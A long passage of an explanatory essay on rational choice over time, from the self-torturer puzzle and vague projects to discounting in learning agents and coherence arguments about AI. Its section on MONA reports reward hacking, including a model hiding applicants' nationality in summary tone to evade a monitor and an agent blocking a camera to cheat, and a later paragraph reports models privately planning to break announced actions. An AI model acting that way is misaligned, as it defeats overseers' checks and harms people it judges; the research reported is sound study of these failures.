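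Tenenbaum and Raffman mainly object to how orthodox theory treats single offers. In their version of the puzzle, each step pays $100,000. Barry has chronic back pain exactly as bad as the pain at the self-torturer's supposed best setting. Trustworthy researchers offer him $100,000 for one injection, which will make his back worse by an amount he can't detect. Surely he may accept. But if he is also as rich as the self-torturer would be at that setting, he should refuse according to orthodox theory. Tenenbaum and Raffman think a good solution should let a person accept any one step on its own while requiring her to stop somewhere in the series. They call this requirement Non-Segmentation.

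Budolfson takes the objection seriously and imagines someone who starts at the best setting, gets a single offer to move up by one, and knows that accepting will leave her worse off overall. Accepting can still seem reasonable, because $10,000 looks like a significant gain and the loss looks insignificant. One could justify this with the principle that it is rational to prefer an option that is significantly better in one respect and not significantly worse in any other. But that principle allows insignificant losses to add up to a terrible one. On the table's scale, where the best setting scores 500, the person in Budolfson's example would lose about 0.01. People's intuitions are unlikely to be sensitive to a loss that small, so the example is weaker evidence against an optimum than it first appears.

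Tenenbaum and Raffman's smoking example is harder to dismiss because every step in it is identical. Suppose each cigarette has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing cancer, whatever the person smoked before. Smoking twenty a day for thirty years then carries a risk of about 89%. If each cigarette also brings the same pleasure, a smoker with stable preferences faces the same trade-off every time, so orthodox theory seems to allow only always smoking or never smoking. But Tenenbaum and Raffman think a person can rationally smoke a few cigarettes and then quit to protect her health.

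A defender of the orthodox view can accept the stricter verdict that, on these assumptions, if a lifetime of smoking isn't worth the risk, the first cigarette isn't either. That verdict is reasonable for smoking, but less appealing for another of Tenenbaum and Raffman's examples, someone who occasionally drives slightly over the speed limit when late for a meeting.

### Projects without an exact finishing line

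Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution begins with what they call vague projects, which have no definite point of completion and no exact standard of success. Suppose you are writing a book. They list five facts about your situation:

1. Finishing the book takes many separate moments of work.
2. Skipping any one of them would not have stopped you from finishing.
3. At many of these moments you would rather do something else, because working just then is so unlikely to make a difference.
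4. If you had done something else every time you preferred to, you would not have written the book.
5. You would rather work at every available moment than not write the book at all.

One Sunday afternoon, you put down the newspaper and go back to working on your book, though you don't feel like it. After finishing the book, you realise that you could have read another article and still finished. That doesn't mean you were wrong to stop reading, because you had to work for enough moments to finish the book, even though no particular moment was necessary.

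A writer never reaches a point where they must stop putting off work on a book, because no single extra minute away from the desk would make an acceptable book unacceptable, or at least none that the writer could identify. Someone who needs milk and has passed six of the seven shops on the way home does reach such a point, since they must stop at the seventh.

Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that a person with a vague project must do enough over the whole period to complete it, and that at any given moment she may work on it even if she would prefer to do something else. But this permission doesn't allow her to keep writing a book while someone she loves is in a burning building, or to spend her last hours on a book she has no hope of finishing.

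The self-torturer's vague project is to live a life relatively free of pain. This project permits her to stop at a setting even though she prefers the next one, and requires her to do so before her pain gets too bad. Barry doesn't need to use this permission, because one injection doesn't threaten his project.

Tenenbaum built this into a general theory of rationality in his 2020 book *Rational Powers in Action*. In *Rational Powers in Action III*, a short summary of part of the book, he illustrates the theory with someone baking a cake who turns off her mixer to hear the radio. No single extra moment of listening will ruin the cake, but if she keeps listening, the whipped eggs will eventually turn to mush. She is rational if she stops listening at any point that leaves time for both a decent cake and a decent amount of radio.

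Tenenbaum draws three conclusions. A person can act irrationally over an afternoon without being irrational at any moment in it. Even if she could calculate perfectly, she would often have to aim for enough of each thing she wants, because no combination of baking and listening is best. She doesn't need the future-directed intentions that Bratman's planning theory relies on, because the ordinary requirement to take the means to her ends already applies to actions that take time.

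The blog post *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) objects that our interest in avoiding pain is a matter of degree, not vague, and that the same is true of writing a book. It would be odd for a writer to aim for a book that is just vaguely good enough. If any improvement makes the book more valuable, each hour of work can add a little value, and the argument for a best stopping point applies again.

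Elson's *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* (2016) compares these cases with the ancient paradox of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing all the grains does. If vague projects are just more examples of this paradox, they give us no special reason to revise the theory of rational choice. Elson argues that Tenenbaum and Raffman's attempt to set the self-torturer apart from the paradox fails, and that it wouldn't cover most vague projects even if it succeeded. Tenenbaum and Raffman's best reply is the smoking case, where the problem remains even though the risk of cancer has exact values.

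### How good is good enough?

Andreou (2023), in *Instrumental rationality and proceeding acceptably over time*, agrees with Tenenbaum that rationality applies to long stretches of action and that looped preferences need not be irrational. She disagrees with him on three points.

Andreou doubts that someone can fail at a long project without being irrational at any moment. Someone who turns on the oven at noon to bake a cake is already making a cake at noon, even if a kitchen fire soon stops them. Similarly, a writer who browses the web with a document called "book" open may at that moment be wasting his life. A minute of browsing is harmless in itself, but he is irrational during that minute because of the larger thing he is doing. Andreou and Tenenbaum both explain the failure by the long pattern, so their dispute makes little difference to what the writer should do, and neither can tell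 him at which minute he should have stopped browsing.

Her second objection is that "good enough" is too low a standard. Suppose the self-torturer finds setting 0 satisfactory but would find setting 20 great. Stopping at 0 then seems to be a mistake, even though 0 is good enough.

Her third objection concerns waste. In an example from Tenenbaum, Larry is choosing between being a professional footballer and a stay-at-home father. He ranks neither above the other, but he doesn't consider them exactly equal, so a difference of $200 wouldn't settle the matter. He spends $200 on a ball and net, then changes his mind ten minutes later and becomes a stay-at-home father. Tenenbaum doesn't count this as irrational unless Larry changes his mind so often that he runs short of money. Andreou thinks wasting $200 once is already a mistake, because Larry could have been a stay-at-home father with an extra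 $200, and he ranked no other option above that one. The self-torturer can't be held to this standard, because whatever setting she chooses, she prefers another.

She still needs a standard, and Andreou provides one in *Choosing Well*. People prefer some outcomes to others, and they also sort outcomes into categories such as terrible, poor, good and great. Andreou calls the preferences relational appraisals and the sorting judgements categorial appraisals. In the chapter *Instrumental Rationality Revamped*, she argues that instrumental rationality must take account of both.

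Andreou thinks that if the self-torturer had only her preferences, we couldn't call 1,000 a worse place to stop than 20, because she prefers some other setting to each. But she also sorts settings into categories, which needn't form a loop as her preferences do. She might consider the lowest settings satisfactory, somewhat higher ones great, and the highest terrible. Unless something unexpected happens, her choices together must not leave her in a lower category than she could have reached, so if great settings are available, she must end up at one. If every setting is either bad or terrible, a bad one is rationally acceptable even though it isn't good enough.

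The categories have vague boundaries, so no single step takes the self-torturer from a setting that is clearly great to one that clearly isn't. Andreou therefore applies the requirement to the whole series, contrary to time-slice rationality. If the self-torturer counts any setting worth at least 450 in the table as great, she may stop anywhere from 47 to 173, whereas orthodox theory requires her to stop at exactly 100. Budolfson argues that orthodox theory can also explain the categories, because settings near the best one will naturally seem great.

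Budolfson was writing for a symposium on Andreou's *Choosing Well* in the journal *Philosophia*. Tenenbaum's contribution, *The Categorial and the Relational in Rational Choice* (2024), examines whether categories can determine what is rational for someone with the self-torturer's pattern of preferences. Bratman's contribution, *The Messiness of Instrumental Rationality*, takes up one of Andreou's themes, that rationality can cope with untidy attitudes. Adler (2025), reviewing the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, contrasts it with a "classical model" on which preferences are rational if and only if they are complete and transitive. Andreou rejects both requirements, since she allows preference loops and pairs of options that a person can't rank.

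### Thoma's rule for looped preferences

Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, argues that Andreou makes two changes, judging a whole series of choices and using categories, when only the first may be needed. If we judge a whole series of choices, we can use all of the agent's preferences among the possible outcomes, including those between settings that are far apart. These preferences may be enough to rule out the terrible settings.

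For this she uses the Uncovered-Choice Rule, which Nicholas Miller introduced in 1980 in work on tournaments and majority voting. Option A covers option B if the agent prefers A to B and also prefers A to every option that B beats. The rule forbids choosing a covered option, because it loses to the option that covers it and has no compensating advantage over that option.

One example is a device with five settings. The agent prefers each setting to the one below it, as the self-torturer does, but in some pairs of settings that are further apart, she prefers the lower one.

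| Setting | She prefers it to | She prefers these to it | Does another setting cover it? | May she end up there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 4 | 1, 2 | Yes, 1 does | No |
| 1 | 0, 3, 4 | 2 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0, 1, 4 | 3 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | 0, 1, 4 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | 0, 1, 2 | Yes, 0 and 1 do | No |

One setting covers another if it beats that setting and everything that setting beats. Setting 1 covers 0 because the self-torturer prefers 1 to 0, and 1 also beats 3 and 4, the only settings that 0 beats. Settings 0 and 1 both cover 4 because they beat it and also beat 3, the only setting that 4 beats. Nothing covers 2, because only 3 beats it and 3 beats no other setting. Nothing covers 3, because none of the settings that beat it also beats 2.

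If she followed her preference at each step, she would go from 0 to 4. The rule requires her to stop at 1, 2 or 3, even though she prefers to move up from each of them. This is consistent with the rest of the rule, which would require her to choose one of those three even if she could pick any setting at once, although she prefers some other setting to each of them.

The rule is less convincing about 3. The agent would rather be at 0 than at 3, yet the rule lets her end up at 3 and forbids her to stay at 0. Andreou considers the idea that a person should never end up with something she likes less than what she started with, but finds it ad hoc, because someone with looped preferences always has to settle for an option she likes less than another. Andreou's categories might still exclude 3. If the agent considers 1 good and 3 merely okay, with 2 on the borderline, Andreou's requirement rules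 out 3, which Thoma's rule allows.

Thoma looks for cases in which her rule allows an option from a needlessly low category. She finds them only where the agent's preferences and categories are so badly mismatched that one or the other must be mistaken. In the five-setting example, though, the agent never prefers something clearly okay to something clearly good, only setting 3 to a borderline case. Categories may therefore still rule out some options that Thoma's rule allows, at least when the steps are this large.

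Backward induction would also keep this agent away from 4. At 3 she would move up to 4. At 2 she foresees this and stops, because she prefers 2 to 4. At 0 and 1 she foresees that she will stop at 2, which she prefers to both, so she moves up to 2.

But this result depends on where the dial ends. Suppose the device also has a setting 5, which she prefers to 4 but likes less than all the others. At 4 she would now go on to 5, so at 3 she would stop. She prefers 3 to 2, so at 2 she would go on. At 1 she foresees ending up at 3, which she likes less than 1, so she stops there. Adding a setting she never reaches has moved her stopping point from 2 to 1. She also can't always rely on foresight, which, as Thoma notes, doesn't protect people with looped preferences from money pumps.

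Thoma defends a rule based on preferences but argues that preferences aren't the ultimate standard of rationality. People usually deliberate by asking what counts for and against each option, and they form a preference only near the end, so the preference can misrepresent what they care about. Someone might even prefer an option that is worse in one respect and better in none, and it would be strange if rationality then required her to choose it. Economists who try to work out what people really want from inconsistent choices also have to treat some preferences as mistakes.

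Thoma thinks the same is true of Andreou's categories. A person who calls a setting great is also summing up what she thinks of the pain and the money, and she can get the sum wrong. For Thoma, the true standard is her attitude to each separately. This fits Thoma's earlier view that a tempted person should be guided by her underlying concerns. But it leaves the hard part of the self-torturer's problem unsolved, because she already knows that she dislikes pain and likes money, but not how to combine the two. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, likewise argues that even if moving up satisfied her preferences better every time, it might sometimes not be what she ought to do.

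### Deciding when to stop

Quinn thought the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point at the start and keep to it. White (2017) describes this as the most common approach, but considers it incomplete, along with Tenenbaum and Raffman's account. Defenders of planning have to explain which plans are reasonable and why the self-torturer shouldn't revise her plan when she reaches the stopping point and still prefers to go on.

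Bratman's answer relies on regret, and it works less well here than for the second glass of wine. Suppose the self-torturer plans to stop at 100. If she moves up to 101 and stops there, she will have an extra $10,000 and feel no different, so she will have little to regret. She will regret abandoning the plan only if the extra step leads to hundreds more. Whether she would regret going past 100 therefore depends on what she would do at 101, where she will have the same reason to go on.

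Budolfson doubts the self-torturer could choose a sensible stopping point in advance. She couldn't learn what it is like to live with the pain of a setting for years, or what the money would mean to her by then, by trying that setting for a few minutes. He suggests she keep moving up until she can tell she has passed the best setting, and then stop.

He compares this to a game in which someone secretly draws a number between 1 and 1,000. On each day *n*, the player can stop or stay in. Staying in wins her $10,000 if the number is greater than *n* and loses her $100 otherwise. She doesn't know when she will start losing, but she should keep playing until she loses once. The strategy works because the first loss is obvious and costs only $100.

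The self-torturer may not get such a clear signal. On the figures in the table, she would do well if she noticed the decline by setting 173, where she still has 90% of her maximum possible gain. But if she noticed only when she began to wish she had never started, she would already have passed 400, and she can't go back. Budolfson's advice is therefore dangerous unless people notice damage early. Someone deciding how much to smoke would do better to set a cautious limit in advance.

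His advice also raises a problem for Andreou, who allows the self-torturer to stop anywhere in the highest category. Budolfson argues that a self-torturer at the lower end of that category can't yet know that she is in it. If she stops there while things are still improving, she may be giving up too soon.

### Managing oneself too closely

Andreou uses the same structure to explain some everyday failures of self-control. Timothy Luke Williamson's *Managing temptation* illustrates her account with someone who has a paper to write and a new video game, *Zelda*. Every day he prefers one more day of play to a day of writing, and after a month he has written nothing. He would much rather have played for a few days and written the paper.

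On the traditional view, which Andreou calls the foreign force paradigm, a part of the player's psychology that he doesn't identify with has taken control of him. Andreou thinks this is often wrong when each step makes only a trivial difference. The player may be fully in control of what he does but manage himself badly. He makes a sensible plan to stop after ten days, then keeps reopening it, as a manager might keep interfering with work that employees would do better if left alone. He never decides to abandon the paper, but he makes a series of small adjustments to the plan. Andreou recommends habits that limit how often people reconsider such decisions.

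Williamson finds this puzzling. He argues that preferences like the player's can be rational only if people can make plans and carry them out. Someone who reasons properly about a plan should then find that more thought helps him keep to it. He supports this by considering three accounts of planning:

- The player might assess whole plans, so that on day 11 the plan he made already rules out playing.
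- He might want to be steadfast, and so prefer to stop because that is what he planned.
- He might ask what would happen if he acted on the same kind of reason every day, and see that he would never write the paper.

On each account, if he deliberates carefully on day 11, he will conclude that he should stop. If he plays anyway, Williamson thinks the reason must be temptation. The game is on a bright screen in front of him, while the plan is abstract. Since he has committed himself to the plan, he can't identify with a desire that overrides it, so a foreign force is at work after all. If he had merely forgotten the plan, he would have deliberated too little, not too much.

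Andreou's side has some support. On day 11 the player might replace his plan with an equally acceptable one that has him stop after eleven days, and he fully endorses the preference behind the change. He can do the same the next day without ever feeling overpowered. Williamson can reply that he should have kept to the first plan, because neither his preferences nor his beliefs had changed. But that shows only that revising the plan was a mistake, not that a desire he disowns led him to make it.

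Williamson doesn't reject Andreou's approach altogether. *Self-Control and Planning* (2024), Andreou's reply to him, quotes his remark that the approach is especially fruitful. He agrees that people often think best when they step back from individual decisions, and that good habits can spare them many moments of temptation. But habits can't remove all of these moments from a long project. Someone who spends a year writing a book and plans to play *Zelda* once a week will have to review that plan from time to time. Some of those reviews will fall on days when the writer badly wants to play and needs self-control as well as good management.

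## Short horizons in built agents, 2015 to 2026

The designer of a learning agent can set its patience in advance, often with a single number, whereas a person has to work with whatever patience she has. A short horizon can serve the designer's aims without serving the aims that the agent's planning or training leads it to pursue, or the reverse.

### Setting the horizon

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward, a score the designer assigns to what happens. The agent normally tries to maximize its total reward over time, with each step of delay multiplying a reward's weight by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. This is the constant-rate discounting of Strotz's harmony case.

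A reward of 1 on every step forever has a discounted total of 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1−γ). Designers call this figure the effective horizon and use it as a rule of thumb for how many steps ahead the agent looks. When γ is 0.9, the effective horizon is 10 steps, but a reward ten steps away still keeps about 35% of its weight, so the horizon isn't a cut-off.

Suppose an agent can have 1 unit in 5 steps or 2 units in 15.

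| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | 10 steps | 100 steps |
| Value now of 1 unit in 5 steps | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Value now of 2 units in 15 steps | 0.41 | 1.72 |
| Choice | 1 unit | 2 units |

Neither agent switches its preference as the rewards get closer, because the ratio between the rewards' values stays the same, as it did for the exponential agents choosing between 50 and 100. The agent with the lower γ may still be too impatient for its designer's purposes.

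With a hard cut-off, an agent's preferences can change as time passes. Take an agent that counts every reward in the next ten steps in full and ignores the rest. It can collect 1 unit on step 5 or 2 units on step 12, but not both. At the start it considers only the 1 unit, so it heads for that. Two steps later the 2 units come within its horizon, and it switches to them if it still can. This reversal favours the larger, later reward, whereas temptation favours the smaller, earlier one, but the agent has still wasted two steps.

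### When the agent knows little

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that an agent can make better plans with a shorter horizon. Designers have often shortened the horizon to save computation and accepted somewhat worse plans. Marek Petrik and Bruno Scherrer had found in 2009 that a lower discount factor can help an agent that plans with a simplified model of the world. Jiang and colleagues explained why it helps when the model comes from too little data, and later research on the question starts from their explanation.

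Jiang and colleagues distinguish two discount factors. The evaluation factor is part of the problem and expresses what the designer wants, while the planning factor is a setting the designer can adjust. The agent estimates from experience how its actions change the world, then plans as if the estimate were exactly right. The researchers ask which planning factor leads to the best results as measured by the evaluation factor.

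They explain this by counting policies, where a policy specifies one action for every state. The rewards are held fixed, while the way the world responds to the agent's actions can vary. If γ is 0, the only policy that can be best is to take the highest immediate reward in each state, assuming no ties. As γ rises, policies are added to the set that can be best in some possible world, and none is removed. With 10 states and 2 actions there are 1,024 policies, and at least 256 of them can be best if γ is high enough and some states offer better rewards than others.

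An agent with many candidates and little data is likely to pick one that happens to suit the accidents of its sample. Statisticians call this overfitting. A short horizon reduces the risk by leaving fewer candidates. If H is the planning horizon, H* the evaluation horizon and R the largest possible reward on one step, then with probability at least 1 − δ the agent's loss is no more than

(H* − H) · R + 2H² · R · √( ln(2SAN/δ) / 2n )

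Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, N is the number of candidate policies, and n is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state. The first term is the loss from looking less far ahead than the designer would like. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, and it grows with the horizon and shrinks with more data. An intermediate horizon is often best.

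To test this, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions and set the evaluation factor at 0.99. The agents learned from between 5 and 50 short runs of random actions, then planned with eleven factors. The best planning factor averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, rising with the amount of data. By the rule of thumb, the agents did best when they looked two or three steps ahead, even though the evaluation factor corresponded to a horizon of a hundred steps.

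The random problems probably favour short horizons. Each action leads at random to one of five states, so its effects soon fade and an agent loses little by ignoring the distant future. It would lose much more if taking a small reward early ruled out a large one later. But Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a game-like exploration task, where the agent knew the rules and could sample only a limited number of possible futures. The agent scored best with an intermediate search depth, and the best depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

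Andreou's investor skips a forecast because it isn't worth the effort. In these experiments, the forecast can do harm even if it takes no effort, because the agent trusts distant predictions as much as near ones. An agent that weighted each prediction by its reliability could, in principle, plan over the full horizon without this harm. Shortening the horizon is a crude way to compensate when an agent can't tell how reliable its predictions are.

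Later researchers have refined the use of short horizons. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets a separate horizon for each state according to how far the model's errors build up around it, and reports much more efficient learning. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) showed that for several learning methods, lowering the discount factor is equivalent to adding an explicit penalty of the kind statisticians use against overfitting. How much a lower discount factor helps depends strongly on the data.

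Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, studied which features of a problem limit the loss from a short horizon when the agent has an accurate model. Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, combined that work with the research on poor models. They conclude that short horizons may be especially useful when the agent can't observe everything that matters. An agent whose actions don't affect the next state can use a γ of 0 and lose nothing. Their example is a product recommendation system in which today's recommendation doesn't affect how tomorrow's will turn out.

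### When the designer doesn't trust the reward

In Jiang and colleagues' problems, the reward measures exactly what the designer wants, and the agent goes wrong only because it lacks knowledge. Designers may also want a short horizon for an agent that plans very well, if the reward is a poor measure of what they want. Such an agent may engage in reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. A hack that takes several steps can be particularly hard to notice, because each step may look harmless.

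In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a remedy called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Training adjusts each action only by the reward for that action, as if γ were 0. Part of that reward is an overseer's judgement, made without waiting for the results, of how much the action will help later. This is meant to keep the agent useful over longer tasks. The agent has no incentive to prepare a later hack, because training never credits an action with the rewards that follow it.

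The Google DeepMind team compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. In one, a language model wrote tests and then code, and earned reward for valid tests and for code that passed them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, and then poor code that passed. The MONA model earned less reward in training but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

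In another task, a model summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from its own summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a very low debt-to-income ratio, but wrote that the same figures left an English applicant with very little disposable income. The monitor detected almost none of this. The MONA model performed about as well as possible without using nationality.

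The last task takes place on a small grid, where an agent should push one box into a hole in view of a camera. If it blocks the camera, it can push in two boxes and score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the rates from the original team's published data. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

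In the coding task, the short horizon reduces the agent's reward but gives the designer better code. The MONA agent's training objective never included the later rewards that it misses, so it isn't self-defeating like the naive viewer, who relies on a later step that she won't take. It is closer to the impatient agent with a constant discount rate, except that its designer chose the impatience.

A MONA agent has no incentive to learn a good strategy that its overseer can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues mention the program AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They prove that a MONA agent would act optimally if the overseer's approval perfectly forecast the value of acting optimally afterwards, but no real overseer can forecast this perfectly. For this reason they didn't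 recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose failures people could still detect and correct. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step, such as writing code that stores the expected answers.

Whether the agent hacks depends heavily on the source of the approval. In one version of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model finished each application and the overseer rewarded the summary according to the result. The agent learned to steer the copy through the tone of the summary, and the hacking returned. Even with sound approval, an agent with a short horizon can find a hack by chance. A slightly longer horizon can also earn less. Farquhar and colleagues construct a problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead collects 91 and one that looks two steps ahead collects −91.

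Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the grid task with one that had learned from examples, which is closer to what a designer would have in practice. The best of these agents never cheated, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. These agents also trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and mostly in single runs. The result doesn't settle whether a learned overseer can make the method both safe and useful.

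### Working out what a tempted person wants

Designers who want an agent to serve someone else often infer what that person wants from their choices. This goes wrong if the program assumes that people plan optimally. Suppose it observes the television viewers, who before the break would both most like to watch one episode. The naive viewer watches two every afternoon, so the program concludes that she likes two best. The sophisticated viewer leaves the television off, so the program concludes that she doesn't care for the show.

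*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a program that infers people's preferences from their choices. It simulates people with different tastes, beliefs and degrees of hyperbolic discounting, some naive and some sophisticated, and checks which of them would have made the observed choices. In one example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth has similar tastes and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. If Alice is a naive planner, the program infers that she prefers the café to the doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to keep her from stopping when she passed the shop.

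In another test, a person went to the doughnut shop twice and the café once. A program that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred that the person preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as a random error. The new program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues also asked 50 people, and 54% said the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. They present this as agreement with the program, but the result is hard to distinguish from an even split. Their stronger evidence comes from 120 people who rated explanations of the two routes after seeing signs that the walker liked the café. The explanations they rated highest were that the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it.

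A few choices rarely show whether an agent gave in to temptation, because ignorance can lead to the same choices. Beth, for example, might have taken the long way round because she wanted noodles and didn't know the noodle shop had closed.

The program also assumes that the preferences that count are the values a person gives each option before any discounting, much as O'Donoghue and Rabin judge welfare from a period in which nothing is immediate. Someone who gave more authority to Alice's ranking outside the doughnut shop could accept the same account of her planning and still tell an assistant to buy her doughnuts. The designer's aims can also interfere, since a company that earns money from every episode has little reason to correct the mistake about the naive viewer.

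### Do language-model agents keep to their plans?

In many recent agents, a language model chooses actions one at a time, such as which link to open or which command to run. Nobody sets a discount factor γ for these choices while the agent is running, so researchers have to measure its horizon.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that step-by-step reasoning often amounts to picking whatever looks best next, which is what Gustafsson means by "myopic". They had models answer questions by following links through a network of facts, and added traps, links that looked promising but led to bad regions of the network. Models that scored one step at a time often took a trap at the start and rarely recovered. When the researchers forced a correct first step, those models did as well as ones that looked ahead. The tests mainly used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, so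 they are weak evidence of how far the strongest current agents look ahead.

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose simulating the consequences of each action, committing only to the next one and then planning again. Constant replanning would be risky for the television viewer, but it is fairly safe for an agent whose goal stays fixed throughout the task. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) finds that agents committed to long plans risk failed actions when their assumptions prove wrong, while those that commit to little need more calls to the model, and so more computation. A designer can also help an agent keep track of its goal by rewarding it for reaching milestones. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), by Wang, Gooding and colleagues, this raised an open model's success rate on web tasks from 6.4% to 43.0%.

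An agent can care about the future and still fail to plan for it. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found that language models discounted delayed money three to eight times less steeply than people do. The researchers also offered 30 models $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and in some versions set a deadline of one to five years, which only the $20,000 could meet. One small model still chose the larger sum about half the time, depending largely on the order of the options. Only leading commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly in 95% to 100% of cases. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, found that reasoning models chose later rewards when prompted to be future-oriented.

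The closest test of temptation is a version of Mischel's experiments with children. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) let agents claim 1 point at any of 20 steps or wait until the end for 2. In 84,540 runs across eight models, mostly small or old, the agents took the single point about one time in six.

An agent that claims the point immediately may be impatient. Giving in later is harder to explain, because the 1 point is always immediate while the 2 points get closer with every step. Under both the exponential and hyperbolic formulas, an agent that waits at the start should find waiting more attractive over time. Yet roughly two-thirds of the lapses came after at least one wait. Some of this may be chance, since the models generated text partly at random, and a slip rate of about 0.7% per step would produce that many late lapses.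 But a steady slip rate wouldn't explain why two of the models gave in mostly near the beginning and near the end.

Agents prompted to play a child had almost nine times the odds of giving in at each step as agents prompted to play an adult, which suggests that many of them were acting a part. The points also existed only in the prompt, so a lapse shows that an agent missed the higher score but not that it defeated an aim of its own. Making the agents question themselves before choosing raised the odds of a lapse by 10%, a small effect but in the direction Holton would expect from reconsideration.

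An agent that departs from its stated plan may never have intended to follow it. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three leading models played repeated games in which each agent planned privately, announced an action and then acted. When agents broke their word, they had mostly planned to do so before the announcement, and in the most deceptive conditions this was true in over 90% of cases. Farmer B would be right not to rely on such an agent, but resolute choice wouldn't help, because the agent already carries out its private plan.

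## Should sequential-choice theory govern designed agents?

Philosophers who argue about resolute choice mostly want to know what rationality requires. Artificial agents also raise the questions of what capable agents will be like and what designers should build. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others, because an irrational kind of preference might still turn up in every agent that companies train, or be the safest kind to build.

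*Money-Pump Arguments* is about what rationality requires. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) tries to predict how highly capable systems will behave and leaves aside whether they are rational. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) is about design. Thornley uses "constructive decision theory" to mean taking simple formal conditions from decision theory and training agents to meet them.

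### From exploitation to expected utility

One influential prediction is that advanced agents will act as if they were maximising expected utility. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued for it in 2007, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and others developed the argument. In outline:

1. If an agent doesn't act like an expected-utility maximiser, others can offer it a series of trades that leaves it with a sure loss.
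2. Sufficiently advanced agents won't accept such a series.
3. So sufficiently advanced agents will act like expected-utility maximisers.

Writers on AI risk call this a coherence argument. It matters to them because they expect agents of this kind to gather resources and to resist anyone who tries to shut them down or change their goals.

The first premise leans on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that an agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

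- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when each comes with the same chance of getting some third option instead.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is good enough to beat B, and another is bad enough to lose to B.

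The theorem contains nothing about trades or losses, so deriving the first premise from it requires a separate argument that violating each condition exposes an agent to a loss. Money pumps are meant to provide that argument.

*Money-Pump Arguments* opens with one. In 1955 a dean has three contracts on his desk: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate's preferences form a loop like Jay's: A over B, B over C, and C over A. The candidate starts with A, then pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, $20 to swap C for B, and $20 to swap B for A.

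A candidate who foresaw this would refuse to start, so Gustafsson describes a second version that works on people with foresight. In the contract case, the dean first asks for $20 to let the candidate keep contract A without further offers. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer B for A, and if the candidate refuses that too, C for A. The candidate reasons backwards. They would accept the last offer and take C, so turning down B would leave them with C. They prefer B to C, so they would take B. Refusing to pay therefore leads to B, and the candidate would rather have A and be $20 poorer, so they pay to keep a contract they already hold.

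Cyclic preferences like these violate transitivity. But Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete. If an agent can leave some options unranked without exposing itself to loss, the coherence argument fails at its first step.

### A loss that incomplete preferences permit

Incomplete preferences are easy to confuse with indifference. Thornley gives the example of someone who picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always takes mint with chips over plain mint. If this person were indifferent between pistachio and mint, they would always take mint with chips over pistachio. We can't represent their preferences by giving each flavour a score, because pistachio would need the same score as two flavours whose own scores differ.

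Suppose an agent prefers A to A−, which is A less a dollar, but doesn't rank either of them against B. It holds A, and someone offers to swap A for B and then B for A−. The agent can make either swap without going against its preferences, but if it makes both, it ends up with A− when it could have kept A. An agent that settles unranked choices by tossing a coin will do this a quarter of the time.

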